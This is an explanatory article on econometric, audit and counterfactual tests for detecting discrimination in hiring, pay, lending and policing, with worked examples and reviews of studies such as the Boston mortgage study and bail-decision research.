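# Econometric tests, audit studies and counterfactual tests for detecting discrimination

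## What a test for discrimination tries to measure

Tests for discrimination are methods for finding out whether employers, lenders and other decision-makers treat people worse because of race, sex, age or another protected attribute, which is a characteristic the law bars from influencing certain decisions. Economists and sociologists have developed most of them since the 1950s, mainly for hiring, pay and credit. More recently, computer scientists have built similar tests for algorithms that rank job applicants or score borrowers. The methods need very different data, but they share a difficulty. Claiming that a lender discriminated against someone means claiming that the lender would have treated that person better had they belonged to another group, which loan files don't show.

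### Why a raw gap settles little

Suppose a bank approves 70 percent of its white mortgage applicants and 50 percent of its Black ones. The difference of 20 percentage points is a raw gap, meaning that it isn't adjusted for anything. This gap can arise even if loan officers treat similar files the same way. Suppose they approve 80 percent of strong files and 40 percent of weak ones, whatever the applicant's race. If three-quarters of the white applicants have strong files and only a quarter of the Black applicants do, the approval rates are exactly 70 and 50 percent.

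A second bank approves 60 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, so it has no raw gap. Its officers approve 80 percent of strong files and 40 percent of weak ones from white applicants, but only 70 and 30 percent from Black applicants. The overall rates match only because three-quarters of the Black applicants have strong files, compared with half of the white applicants. This could well happen if Black borrowers with weak files expect a refusal and do not apply.

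The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Peter Bickel and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 1975, concluded that the admissions committees were nevertheless fair on the whole. Figures for the six largest departments show how this was possible. Four of the six admitted a higher share of women than of men, and one of them admitted 82 percent of its female applicants and 62 percent of its male applicants. But about half of the men had applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into, compared with only about 7 percent of the women.

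Bickel and colleagues blamed earlier schooling and socialisation, which steered women towards crowded fields. The admission counts cannot establish this because they include no measure of applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were unusually able, even equal admission rates would have been a sign of bias. Some departments may also have discouraged women from applying.

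### Treatment and impact in law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that might explain such figures. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as the second bank's officers do. Disparate impact means using a rule that ignores the attribute but burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. This excluded Black workers more often, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with the work.

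The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute on discrimination in lending, allows them, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under that rule, in force since 21 July, the Act does not authorise such claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit on 29 October that seeks to reverse the change. Federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability by August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Justice Department declared the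 federal employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional in June, but that its opinion left in place the employment statute and private and state-law claims.

Most methods economists use are designed to detect disparate treatment. They would not flag a diploma requirement that managers applied equally to everyone, even if it reduced the number of Black workers in good jobs.

### Three reasons for unequal treatment

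An employer can commit disparate treatment for different reasons. Suppose a firm hiring a bookkeeper gives applicants a test scored out of 100. The firm measures job performance on the same scale and will hire anyone whose expected performance is at least 65. Two applicants, one white and one Black, both score 70. The firm hires the white applicant and rejects the Black applicant.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) would attribute this to dislike. The employer expects both people to perform at 70, but dislikes employing a Black bookkeeper and acts as if it carried an extra cost. If that cost is worth 8 points, the Black applicant has to reach 73 instead of 65. This is taste-based discrimination, and it reduces the employer's profit, because the firm rejects somebody 5 points better than it needs. Becker's reasoning implies that competition should gradually weaken such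 employers, as rivals without the prejudice hire the people they reject.

Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) offered an explanation that needs no dislike. A test is a noisy guide to performance, so an employer who wants the best forecast will mix the applicant's own score with the average of the applicant's group:

expected performance = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

*r* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose *r* is 0.5, white applicants average 64 and Black applicants average 56. The forecast is then 67 for the white applicant and 63 for the Black applicant, so only the white applicant clears the bar. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses group membership to guess at something unobserved. The guesses are right on average and the firm profits from them,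 but a Black applicant who scored 70 has lost a job because of how other people perform. Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because members of a group have less reason to invest in training if employers expect little of them.

The averages need not differ. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) developed the case in which the test is less informative about one group. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test's reliability is 0.75 for white applicants and 0.25 for Black applicants, perhaps because its designers tried it out mostly on white people. A white applicant then needs a score of about 67 to get the job, and a Black applicant needs 80. Among low scorers, Black applicants have the advantage. A score of 50 produces a forecast of 52.5 for a white applicant and 57.5 for a Black one.

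Phelps's calculation helps the firm only if the employer has the averages right. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) examines employers who have them wrong. In the earlier example with averages of 64 and 56, suppose the true average for Black applicants is also 64, but the employer believes it is 56. The forecast is still 63 and the firm still rejects the applicant, although a correct forecast would have been 67.

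An outsider who sees only equal scores and unequal answers cannot tell which of these employers made the decision, but the remedies differ. Accurate information about Black applicants would change the misinformed employer's mind but not the prejudiced one's, while a more reliable test would help an able applicant whose group really does have a lower average. A researcher who assumes that employers hold correct beliefs, and who finds that Black and white bookkeepers perform equally well, will conclude that dislike explains the refusals, even if the real cause is a mistaken belief. Bohren and colleagues show in theory and in an experiment that studies which leave out wrong beliefs misclassify them as taste. In their review of empirical work in economics from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7 percent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs, which is a reason to be wary of older findings that employers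 acted from taste.

These motives matter less for the legal question. In each case the firm rejects the Black applicant because of race, which is disparate treatment even when the group averages it relies on are correct.

### The decision that nobody sees

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For each applicant, Y(w) is the decision the firm would make if it took the applicant to be white, and Y(b) is the decision it would make if it took the same applicant to be Black, with 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. A Black applicant loses the job because of race when Y(w) is 1 and Y(b) is 0. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2020 decision on sex discrimination, where it explained that its test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*).

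However, the firm decides on each applicant only once, under one perception of the applicant's race, so the other potential outcome never happens. The table can list both outcomes only because its eight applicants are imaginary.

| Applicant | Race the firm perceives | Y(w) | Y(b) | Decision on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | white | 1 | 0 | 1 |
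| 4 | white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Black | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm's records contain only each applicant's perceived race and the final decision. They show that three of the four white applicants and one of the four Black applicants received offers, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. The potential outcomes show that the firm would have made five offers if it had perceived all eight applicants as white and three if it had perceived them all as Black. The effect of perceived race is therefore two offers in eight, or 25 points. The other 25 points arise because the white applicants were stronger by the firm's own standards. Perceived race changed the result only for applicants 3 and 6, and the records don't distinguish applicant 6, who lost a job to discrimination, from applicant 7, whom the firm would have rejected anyway.

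That figure of 25 points is an estimand, the quantity a study sets out to measure, as distinct from the method used to estimate it. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, define theirs as E[Y(b) − Y(w)], the average difference between the two potential decisions among the people who reach the decision in question. In the table, this difference is −0.25. Because it is an average, opposite biases can cancel out, so a firm with one manager who favours white applicants and another who favours Black applicants might score zero.

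The restriction to people who reach the decision also matters. Gaebler and colleagues consider a prosecutor who reads police reports on arrested people and decides whom to charge. They argue that a study of arrested people can examine discrimination by the prosecutor, even though the police may have made some of the arrests on racial grounds. Other researchers had argued that such a study is unsound unless one assumes, implausibly, that the arrests were free of discrimination. But while the officer perceives the suspect's race before the arrest, the prosecutor perceives it only afterward, so one can still ask whether the prosecutor would have charged the same arrested person had the report described someone of another race. The answer leaves out any discrimination by the police, just as a study of loan officers leaves out people whom the bank discouraged from applying.

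### Confounders, mediators and perceived race

To recover the estimand from records, a researcher has to account for other variables that differ between the groups. A confounder is a variable that is associated with the attribute and affects the decision, but is not part of the attribute's effect. For example, if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher does not have, and these statements are more common in white suspects' cases, their effect on charging would look like an effect of race. The usual remedy is to compare people whose records are otherwise the same. This works if, among those people, perceived race is independent of the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, and the data alone cannot confirm it.

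A mediator, by contrast, is a variable through which part of the effect occurs. On one reading of the Berkeley figures, sex influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced their chance of admission. Comparing men and women within departments leaves out this part of the effect. That is correct for studying how committees treated their applicants, but a mistake for measuring how being a woman affected someone's overall chance of admission to Berkeley.

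The problem is acute for race. If a test imagines varying a person's race from birth, nearly everything in a loan file comes after it, including schooling, income and credit score. These may all be mediators, so there is little a researcher can safely adjust for. It is also unclear what it would mean to change someone's race, a worry that statisticians sum up as "no causation without manipulation." James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 to vary the race that the decision-maker perceives instead, which an experimenter can do by changing the name on an application.

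Perception also happens at a definite moment, such as when the loan officer opens the file. The credit score already exists by then, so the officer's beliefs about the applicant's race can't change it. A score that would mediate the effect of race from birth is therefore a possible confounder of the effect of perceived race, and the researcher should adjust for it.

An estimand based on perceived race does not count discrimination by earlier employers or lenders, even though the score may reflect it. It also misses disparate impact, because under a rule that never uses race, Y(b) equals Y(w) for every applicant. Philosophers still dispute whether race itself can be a cause, but an experiment can measure the effect of perceived race, and that effect corresponds closely to disparate treatment.

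Researchers make up for the missing potential outcome in several ways, each of which rests on a different comparison:

- Benchmark regressions compare decision rates between groups after adjusting for recorded qualifications or risk.
- Outcome tests compare how accepted members of each group later turn out, for example how often they default.
- Economic models of the labour market compare what workers in each group earn with what they produce.
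- In-person audits compare how an employer, lender or landlord treats two trained people with matching qualifications.
- Correspondence studies compare the replies to fictitious written applications that differ in a randomly assigned signal of the attribute, such as a name.
- Attribute swaps compare an algorithm's outputs before and after a change to the attribute, or to a signal of it, in the input.
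- Tests of counterfactual fairness compare a person's actual prediction with the one they would get in a modelled world where the attribute, and everything it causes, were different.

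## Regressions on pay, hiring and loan records

Employers and lenders keep records of whom they hired, what they paid and which loans they refused, so the easiest way to look for discrimination is to analyse those records. The simplest version of a benchmark regression can be calculated without fitting a regression. The researcher groups applicants with identical recorded characteristics into cells, subtracts the white approval rate from the Black approval rate in each cell, and averages the differences, weighting each cell by its share of all applicants. For the earlier bank with no raw gap, the difference is −10 percentage points for both strong and weak files, so the average is also −10 points.

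Real loan files contain dozens of characteristics, and most cells would hold one person or nobody. Researchers therefore usually fit an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁Z + β₂X + error

Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, Z is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and X stands for the recorded characteristics. In a study of pay, Y is the wage. The coefficient β₁ is the adjusted gap. Researchers who use the equation handle empty cells by assuming a pattern, for instance that 20 extra points of credit score raise the chance of approval by the same amount for everybody. If the pattern is wrong, β₁ can be wrong even when X includes every characteristic that matters.

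### Splitting a pay gap in two

A single coefficient also assumes that an employer underpays every woman by the same amount. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working separately, dropped this assumption in 1973. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition fits one wage equation for each group, W = a + bX, and then splits the difference between the average wages. With men as group 1 and women as group 2:

W̄₁ − W̄₂ = b₁(X̄₁ − X̄₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)X̄₂]

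The bars mark averages. The term before the square brackets is the explained part, which comes from differences in recorded characteristics. The bracketed term is the unexplained part, which comes from differences in what the employer pays for the same characteristics. Suppose a firm's hourly wages depend only on sex and experience:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wage (a) | $12 | $11 |
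| Extra pay per year of experience (b) | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Average experience (X̄) | 12 years | 8 years |
| Average wage (W̄) | $24 | $17 |

The gap is $7. Men have four more years of experience, worth $1 each on the men's scale, so experience explains $4. The other $3 is the $1 difference in starting wages plus $2 because women earn 25 cents less than men for each of their eight years of experience.

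Valuing the extra experience on the women's scale instead would make the explained part $3 and the unexplained part $4. Both splits are valid, since paying women on the men's scale would raise their average wage by $3, while paying men on the women's scale would cut theirs by $4. If experience is the only other thing that affects wages, these are the average effects of sex on pay among women and among men. In a firm with equal numbers of women and men, the average effect across everyone is then $3.50. Under further assumptions, which a later section covers, the parts of a decomposition match effects along the paths of a causal model.

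It is tempting to call the unexplained part discrimination and the explained part innocent. Both labels can be wrong.

### Variables missing from the records

Suppose the firm pays everyone on night shifts $5 an hour extra, and that 40 percent of men but only 20 percent of women with the same experience work nights. Then $1 of the unexplained $3 is a night premium. In general, leaving out a variable distorts the gap by

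effect of the variable on the decision × difference in the variable between otherwise similar members of the two groups

which is $5 × 0.2 here. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. It can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it. Gaebler and colleagues simulated a county whose prosecutors were biased against Black suspects, and in which Black people were less likely than white people to be dealing drugs when police encountered them. When the analysis left out the arrest reports, which partly reflected this behaviour, it understated the prosecutors' bias in all 25 versions of the simulation. Each simulated data set started from 100,000 people, yet the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30 percent of the time. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

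### Controls that discrimination has shaped

Adjusting for more variables, the natural remedy, can also introduce bias. In a hypothetical firm with 100 men and 100 women, managers earn $40 an hour and clerks earn $20. Half of the men but only 20 of the women are managers, so men average $30 an hour and women $24. A regression that adjusts for rank finds no gap, because men and women of the same rank earn the same. If the firm passes over women for promotion, the adjustment has removed the discrimination that the study was looking for. This is post-treatment bias, which comes from adjusting for something that the treatment under study has changed.

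As with credit scores, whether a regression should adjust for income depends on when the figure was set. Unlike a credit score, an applicant's recorded income is partly determined by the lender, because loan officers help applicants document what they earn. If they help white applicants more, Black applicants will look poorer on paper, and a regression that adjusts for recorded income will make the resulting refusals look justified. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) looked for this in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* by comparing the incomes borrowers reported in a survey with those their lenders had recorded. Minority borrowers were no more likely than white borrowers to report a higher income than the lender had recorded. The survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it could not rule out unequal help among applicants who were refused.

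### Samples that an earlier decision has selected

Payroll records cover only the people a firm hired. If the firm set a higher standard for Black applicants, its Black employees will tend to be more able than white colleagues with the same recorded credentials, so equal pay for equal credentials will hide underpayment. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) made the same criticism of studies of police records, which leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop.

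Such records can badly mislead. In an invented example, officers come across 100 assaults and 100 cases of jaywalking by people of each race. They stop everyone who commits assault, but only the jaywalkers who are Black.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 100 stops, force in 40 | 100 stops, force in 50 |
| Jaywalking | no stops | 100 stops, force in 20 |
| Share of stops with force | 40% | 35% |

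Suppose officers would have used force on 10 of the white jaywalkers if they had stopped them. Being Black then raises the chance of force by 10 percentage points in either kind of stop. Yet officers appear to treat Black people more gently in the stop records, because so many of the stops of Black people were for trivial offences.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignores selection implies that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. Correcting for selection raises that estimate to about 56,000, and raises the estimated discriminatory share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people from 10 to 39 percent. These figures depend on the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the person had been white, which stop records cannot supply. Knox and colleagues took it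 to be about a third, based on separate research. They later revisited in a *Corrigendum* how they had set that share for one table of estimates, so I trust the direction of the selection correction more than its exact size.

Gaebler and colleagues answer with the narrower estimand described earlier, which concerns only people who reach the decision under study. With M = 1 marking those people, such as suspects whom the police have arrested, this second-stage effect is

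E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

Stop or arrest records can reveal it under two conditions. One is subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

This is the earlier ignorability assumption, applied only to arrested people: given their recorded characteristics X, the race that the prosecutor perceives (Z) is independent (⊥) of the potential decisions. The other condition, overlap, is that every kind of case in the data includes both Black and white people. In the invented example, a record of the offence would let a researcher compare assaults with assaults and recover the correct 10 points. Jaywalking would still fail the overlap condition, because officers stopped no white jaywalkers. Without a record of the offence, subset ignorability fails too, and the comparison gives −5.

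Gaebler and colleagues applied this to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the 14,686 Black suspects and 50 percent of the 11,232 white suspects. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence, place, time and other case details, Black suspects were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be charged than white suspects (confidence interval −1.8 to 0.2), which gives little sign that prosecutors treated Black suspects worse. Men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than similar women (confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7).

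Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied to an earlier draft in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They argued that subset ignorability holds only when separate biases happen to cancel exactly. They pointed out that even if an experimenter could randomly assign the race of the people officers meet, biased stops would leave a mix of assaults and jaywalking among the stops of one racial group and mostly assaults among the stops of the other. Subset ignorability would then require officers to be equally violent in both sets of stops.

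This objection is strong where one officer makes both decisions, because the officer's suspicion or mood can affect the stop and the use of force without entering the record. Gaebler and colleagues accept in their later version that such cases are difficult. The objection is much weaker for a prosecutor who decides from a written file. A researcher with the same file doesn't need to assume that biases cancel out, since nothing else enters the decision. Mortgage lending is closer to the prosecutor's situation, because the underwriter who makes the final decision usually works in a separate department from the loan officer who met the applicant. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how much of the file researchers can obtain.

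### The Boston mortgage study

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 required US lenders to report where they lent. Starting in 1990, they also had to report each applicant's race and income and the decision on the application. The first figures from this expanded data showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data contained no credit histories.

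The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for the missing information on every conventional mortgage application from Black and Hispanic people in 1990, and on a random sample of 3,300 from white people. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) found that the additional data explained much but not all of the disparity, reducing the ratio of minority to white refusal rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. Lenders refused 11 percent of white applicants, and would have refused 17 percent of minority applicants with the same financial, employment and neighbourhood characteristics.

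The remaining gap arose among applicants with blemished records, since 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished records could expect approval. More than four-fifths of all borrowers had some blemish. Lenders could excuse a high debt ratio because of steady saving, or past arrears because of a letter from a creditor, and they seemed more willing to do so for white applicants. Bank examiners would have struggled to notice this in individual files because most refusals had a plausible justification.

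Critics complained of omitted variables, a badly specified model and errors in the data. Others, including Gary Becker, thought the study should have looked at default rates. Tootell, one of the study's authors, disputed that argument, which belongs with outcome tests. Browne's rebuttal, *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics*, reports that race still affected approvals after the analysis incorporated the concerns of some of the strongest critics. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) also concluded in the final article that race still mattered. Bhutta and colleagues put the adjusted gap in that version at about 8 percentage points.

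The excuses for flawed applications remain the hardest part to judge. A regression that omits letters from creditors would exaggerate discrimination if white applicants had more of them unprompted, but adjusting for the letters would hide discrimination if loan officers prompted white applicants to get them.

### Loans that somebody else guarantees

Researchers can also deal with unrecorded risk by studying loans on which the lender doesn't bear it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises, guarantee many ordinary mortgages against default. They charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The lender therefore has the same credit cost for any two borrowers in the same credit-score and loan-to-value category, and default risk should not justify charging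 one of them a higher interest rate.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, applied this reasoning to guaranteed loans and also studied loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On loans guaranteed by the two enterprises, disparities were similar at online "fintech" lenders and other lenders. In a 2018 draft, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the difference on home-purchase loans at 0.08 percentage points, about 14 percent of a lender's average profit margin on a loan.

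These estimates cover more than disparate treatment. Bartlett and colleagues counted any difference that creditworthiness could not justify, because they understood fair-lending law to require this. A lender that charged everyone more in neighbourhoods with few competitors would add to the total even if it never considered race.

The interest rate is also only part of the price, because borrowers can pay "discount points" up front for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages*, found that differences in points offset the gaps in rates, and that lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same schedule of rates and points. Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate*, argued that ordinary regressions on rates and points can mislead when groups prefer different combinations. Using a method that allows for any such preferences, they still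 found racial differences in the prices lenders offered in 2018 and 2019. For the same years, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Whether lenders offer different terms is still disputed, but the average difference per loan looks small.

### Human underwriters and automated ones

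Since 2018, larger lenders have had to report credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios under HMDA. They must also report the recommendation from any automated underwriting system they used. These systems estimate an applicant's risk and check eligibility for government-backed programmes. They may not use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them.

Bhutta and colleagues obtained the confidential version of these data for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white ones, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. It shrank as the researchers adjusted for more:

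| Adjusted for | Black-white gap in refusals | Hispanic-white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and other details | 2 points | 1 point |

The researchers then used the automated systems to look for risk factors missing from their data. After the same detailed adjustments, the systems were still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white ones. Since the systems cannot use race, the difference must come from information that they used but the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves.

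Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient lenders had almost no gap. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to unrecorded risks, and that even the 2-point gap overstates disparate treatment. The 2025 version in the *Journal of Finance* reaches the same conclusion.

The argument is more persuasive for Black applicants than for Asian ones. The automated systems showed almost no unexplained gap for Asian applicants, yet lenders refused them 1.4 points more often than comparable white applicants. Lenders often attributed such refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. That may be because loan officers gave these applicants worse help, and borrower surveys found that minority customers received poorer service. The overall gaps are also averages,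 and for each minority group the researchers plotted, at least ten of the 100 largest lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more.

Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall from 8 points in Boston to 2 points mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because the Boston figure covers conventional loans in 1990 and the 2-point figure comes from a national sample that includes government-insured loans.

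*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports that lenders in New York State refused 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans in 2022. The paper calls this 7.5-point difference the total effect of race, but it is an unadjusted gap. The Black applicants had lower incomes on average and were borrowing a larger share of the home's value.

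Other recent work compares lenders instead of adding controls. *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) found that disparities were considerably smaller when minority borrowers worked with minority loan officers, and that those borrowers also defaulted less. *The Effect of Minority Bank Ownership on Minority Credit* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2025) found a nine-point advantage for minority applicants at banks whose owners belonged to the same group. These results suggest that outcomes depend on who handles an application as well as what it contains. They don't establish prejudice by other officers or banks, because minority officers and owners may be better at judging or assisting these applicants.

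### How strong an unrecorded factor would have to be

Researchers cannot prove that a regression's list of controls is complete, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the entire estimated gap. Suppose that thin cash reserves raise the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points. To account for a 2-point gap, they would have to be 10 points more common among Black applicants than among white applicants with the same recorded file, which is easy to believe. The 8-point gap in Boston would require a difference of 40 points, which is much harder to believe.

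Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a general version in 2020. It describes the missing factor by two shares. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in decisions that the factor would explain, after the recorded characteristics and the protected attribute have explained what they can. R²_Z is the share of the remaining variation in the attribute itself that it would explain. The most that the factor could change β₁ is

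standard error of β₁ × √[df × R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z)]

where df is the number of cases minus the number of estimated coefficients. For the 2.5-point gap between men and women in the prosecutor study, the standard error is about 0.6 points and there are nearly 35,000 cases. A missing factor that explained about 2.3 percent of the remaining variation in both charging and sex could erase the gap. For the 0.8-point racial difference, about 1 percent would be enough.

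To judge whether such a factor is plausible, Gaebler and colleagues measured the strength of the factors in their data. A missing factor as strong as criminal history, or as the presence of a weapon, could not reverse either result. One as strong as the alleged offence would come close to reversing the result for sex and could easily reverse the one for race. In an extreme case, with a missing factor as strong as everything recorded except the offence, the estimated racial effect could exceed 13 points. They still conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging in this county. For race, this conclusion depends on their judgement that no factor missing from their data, such as forensic evidence, both differs as much between Black and white suspects' cases as the alleged offence does and matters as much to prosecutors.

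## Comparing how accepted applicants turn out

Researchers can worry less about gaps in the loan file if they look at what happened after the decision. Gary Becker suggested this in his 1957 book and again in a Nobel lecture published in 1993. A lender that dislikes Black borrowers will turn away some whose loans would have made money, so the Black applicants it accepts should default less often than its white borrowers, or earn the lender more. This comparison is called the outcome test, and it requires only each borrower's group and repayment record. If a loan officer correctly judged an applicant to be safer because of something nobody wrote down, the repayments will reflect it.

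Becker wanted the Boston mortgage study to compare default rates. Studies that did so found that Black mortgage borrowers in the US defaulted, if anything, slightly more often than similar white borrowers, according to *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021). Taken at face value, this would mean that lenders had been favouring Black applicants. Tootell objected that average default rates cannot show whether lenders discriminated, as a small example illustrates.

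### A lender with three credit scores

Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people apply to a lender, and the credit score contains everything anyone could know about their risk.

| Credit score | Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 12% | 20 | 40 |
| 620 | 8% | 30 | 40 |
| 700 | 2% | 50 | 20 |

The lender approves everyone who scores at least 620, whatever their race. It accepts 80 white applicants, of whom 3.4 (4.25 percent) will default on average, and 60 Black applicants, of whom 3.6 (6 percent) will. A researcher using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender had held white applicants to a higher standard.

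The averages differ because more of the white borrowers are far above the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The lender's standard is revealed by the risk of the marginal applicant, whom it is only just willing to accept. Here that applicant has a score of 620 and a risk of 8 percent in both groups.

The same problem can hide severe discrimination. Suppose the lender still accepts every white applicant with a score of 620 but turns down 28 of the 40 Black applicants with that score, purely because of race. It now has 32 Black borrowers, 12 with a score of 620 and 20 with a score of 700. Their default rate is 4.25 percent, the same as for white borrowers. So the slightly higher default rates of Black mortgage borrowers are compatible with both equal treatment and considerable discrimination against Black applicants.

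### Drivers who respond to the police

Averages would be informative if nobody were far from the margin. John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2001) argued that this is true of police searches for drugs, because drivers react to what the police do. If searches of young men in old cars succeed unusually often, officers who care only about finding drugs will search more of them, and those drivers will carry drugs less often. This continues until searches of every kind of driver succeed equally often, so unprejudiced officers should have the same success rate with Black and white drivers. The rate was about a third for both groups on a Maryland highway, and Knowles and colleagues found no sign of prejudice against Black drivers.

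This reasoning doesn't apply well to credit. A driver who expects to be searched can stop carrying drugs, but someone with a credit score of 580 cannot become a safer borrower just because lenders have started to pay attention. Even for policing, critics have found the argument's central assumption hard to reconcile with the evidence.

Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang (2006) dropped the assumption that drivers respond to the risk of being searched and compared officers of different races instead. If white officers search white drivers more often than Black officers do because they are quicker to search in general, they should also search Black drivers more often. If they search Black drivers less often than Black officers do, at least one group of officers must be applying different standards by race. Search success rates offer a similar check. Anwar and Fang found no such reversal among Florida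 highway patrol officers. But there would also be no reversal if officers of every race were biased against Black drivers to a similar degree, so their method can detect only differences in bias between groups of officers.

### Finding the marginal applicant

Some courts and lenders assign cases to decision-makers roughly at random, which lets researchers measure the marginal cases directly. Suppose the lender with three scores assigns applicants at random to either a strict officer, who approves only those with a score of 700, or a lenient one, who also approves those with 620.

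| Per 100 applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Strict officer: loans | 50 | 20 |
| Strict officer: defaults | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lenient officer: loans | 80 | 60 |
| Lenient officer: defaults | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Extra defaults ÷ extra loans | 2.4 ÷ 30 = 8% | 3.2 ÷ 40 = 8% |

The division in the last row recovers the marginal risk without using credit scores. If both officers instead set the bar one step lower for white applicants, with the strict officer accepting them from 620 and the lenient one from 580, the marginal risk for white applicants would be 12 percent, and the gap in marginal risk would reveal the double standard.

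Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the officer as the instrument. It requires that the officer affect repayment only by approving or refusing the loan, and that the lenient officer approve everyone the strict officer would. The second condition, called monotonicity, can fail if officers judge applications differently, for instance if the stricter one is more willing to approve self-employed applicants.

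Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied the method to judges in Miami and Philadelphia deciding whether to release defendants before trial. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the white defendants they only just release should get into more trouble before trial than the Black defendants they only just release. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found this pattern, and it was much stronger among inexperienced and part-time judges. They suspect judges relied on stereotypes that exaggerate how dangerous it is to release Black defendants.

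Dobbie and colleagues applied the same approach to a British lender whose loans averaged about £290, at annual interest rates averaging over 600 percent. Their data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 loan examiners between 2012 and 2014. A rotation system assigned applicants to examiners, who could only accept or refuse them because the company set the loan amount and interest rate. Going from the least to the most lenient examiner raised an applicant's chance of taking out a loan by 36 percentage points.

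The lender earned £570 more from marginal immigrant applicants than from marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much. It earned £347 more from marginal older applicants than from marginal younger ones. The difference between women and men was not significant. Ordinary comparisons of averages showed much smaller gaps because of infra-marginality and omitted variables.

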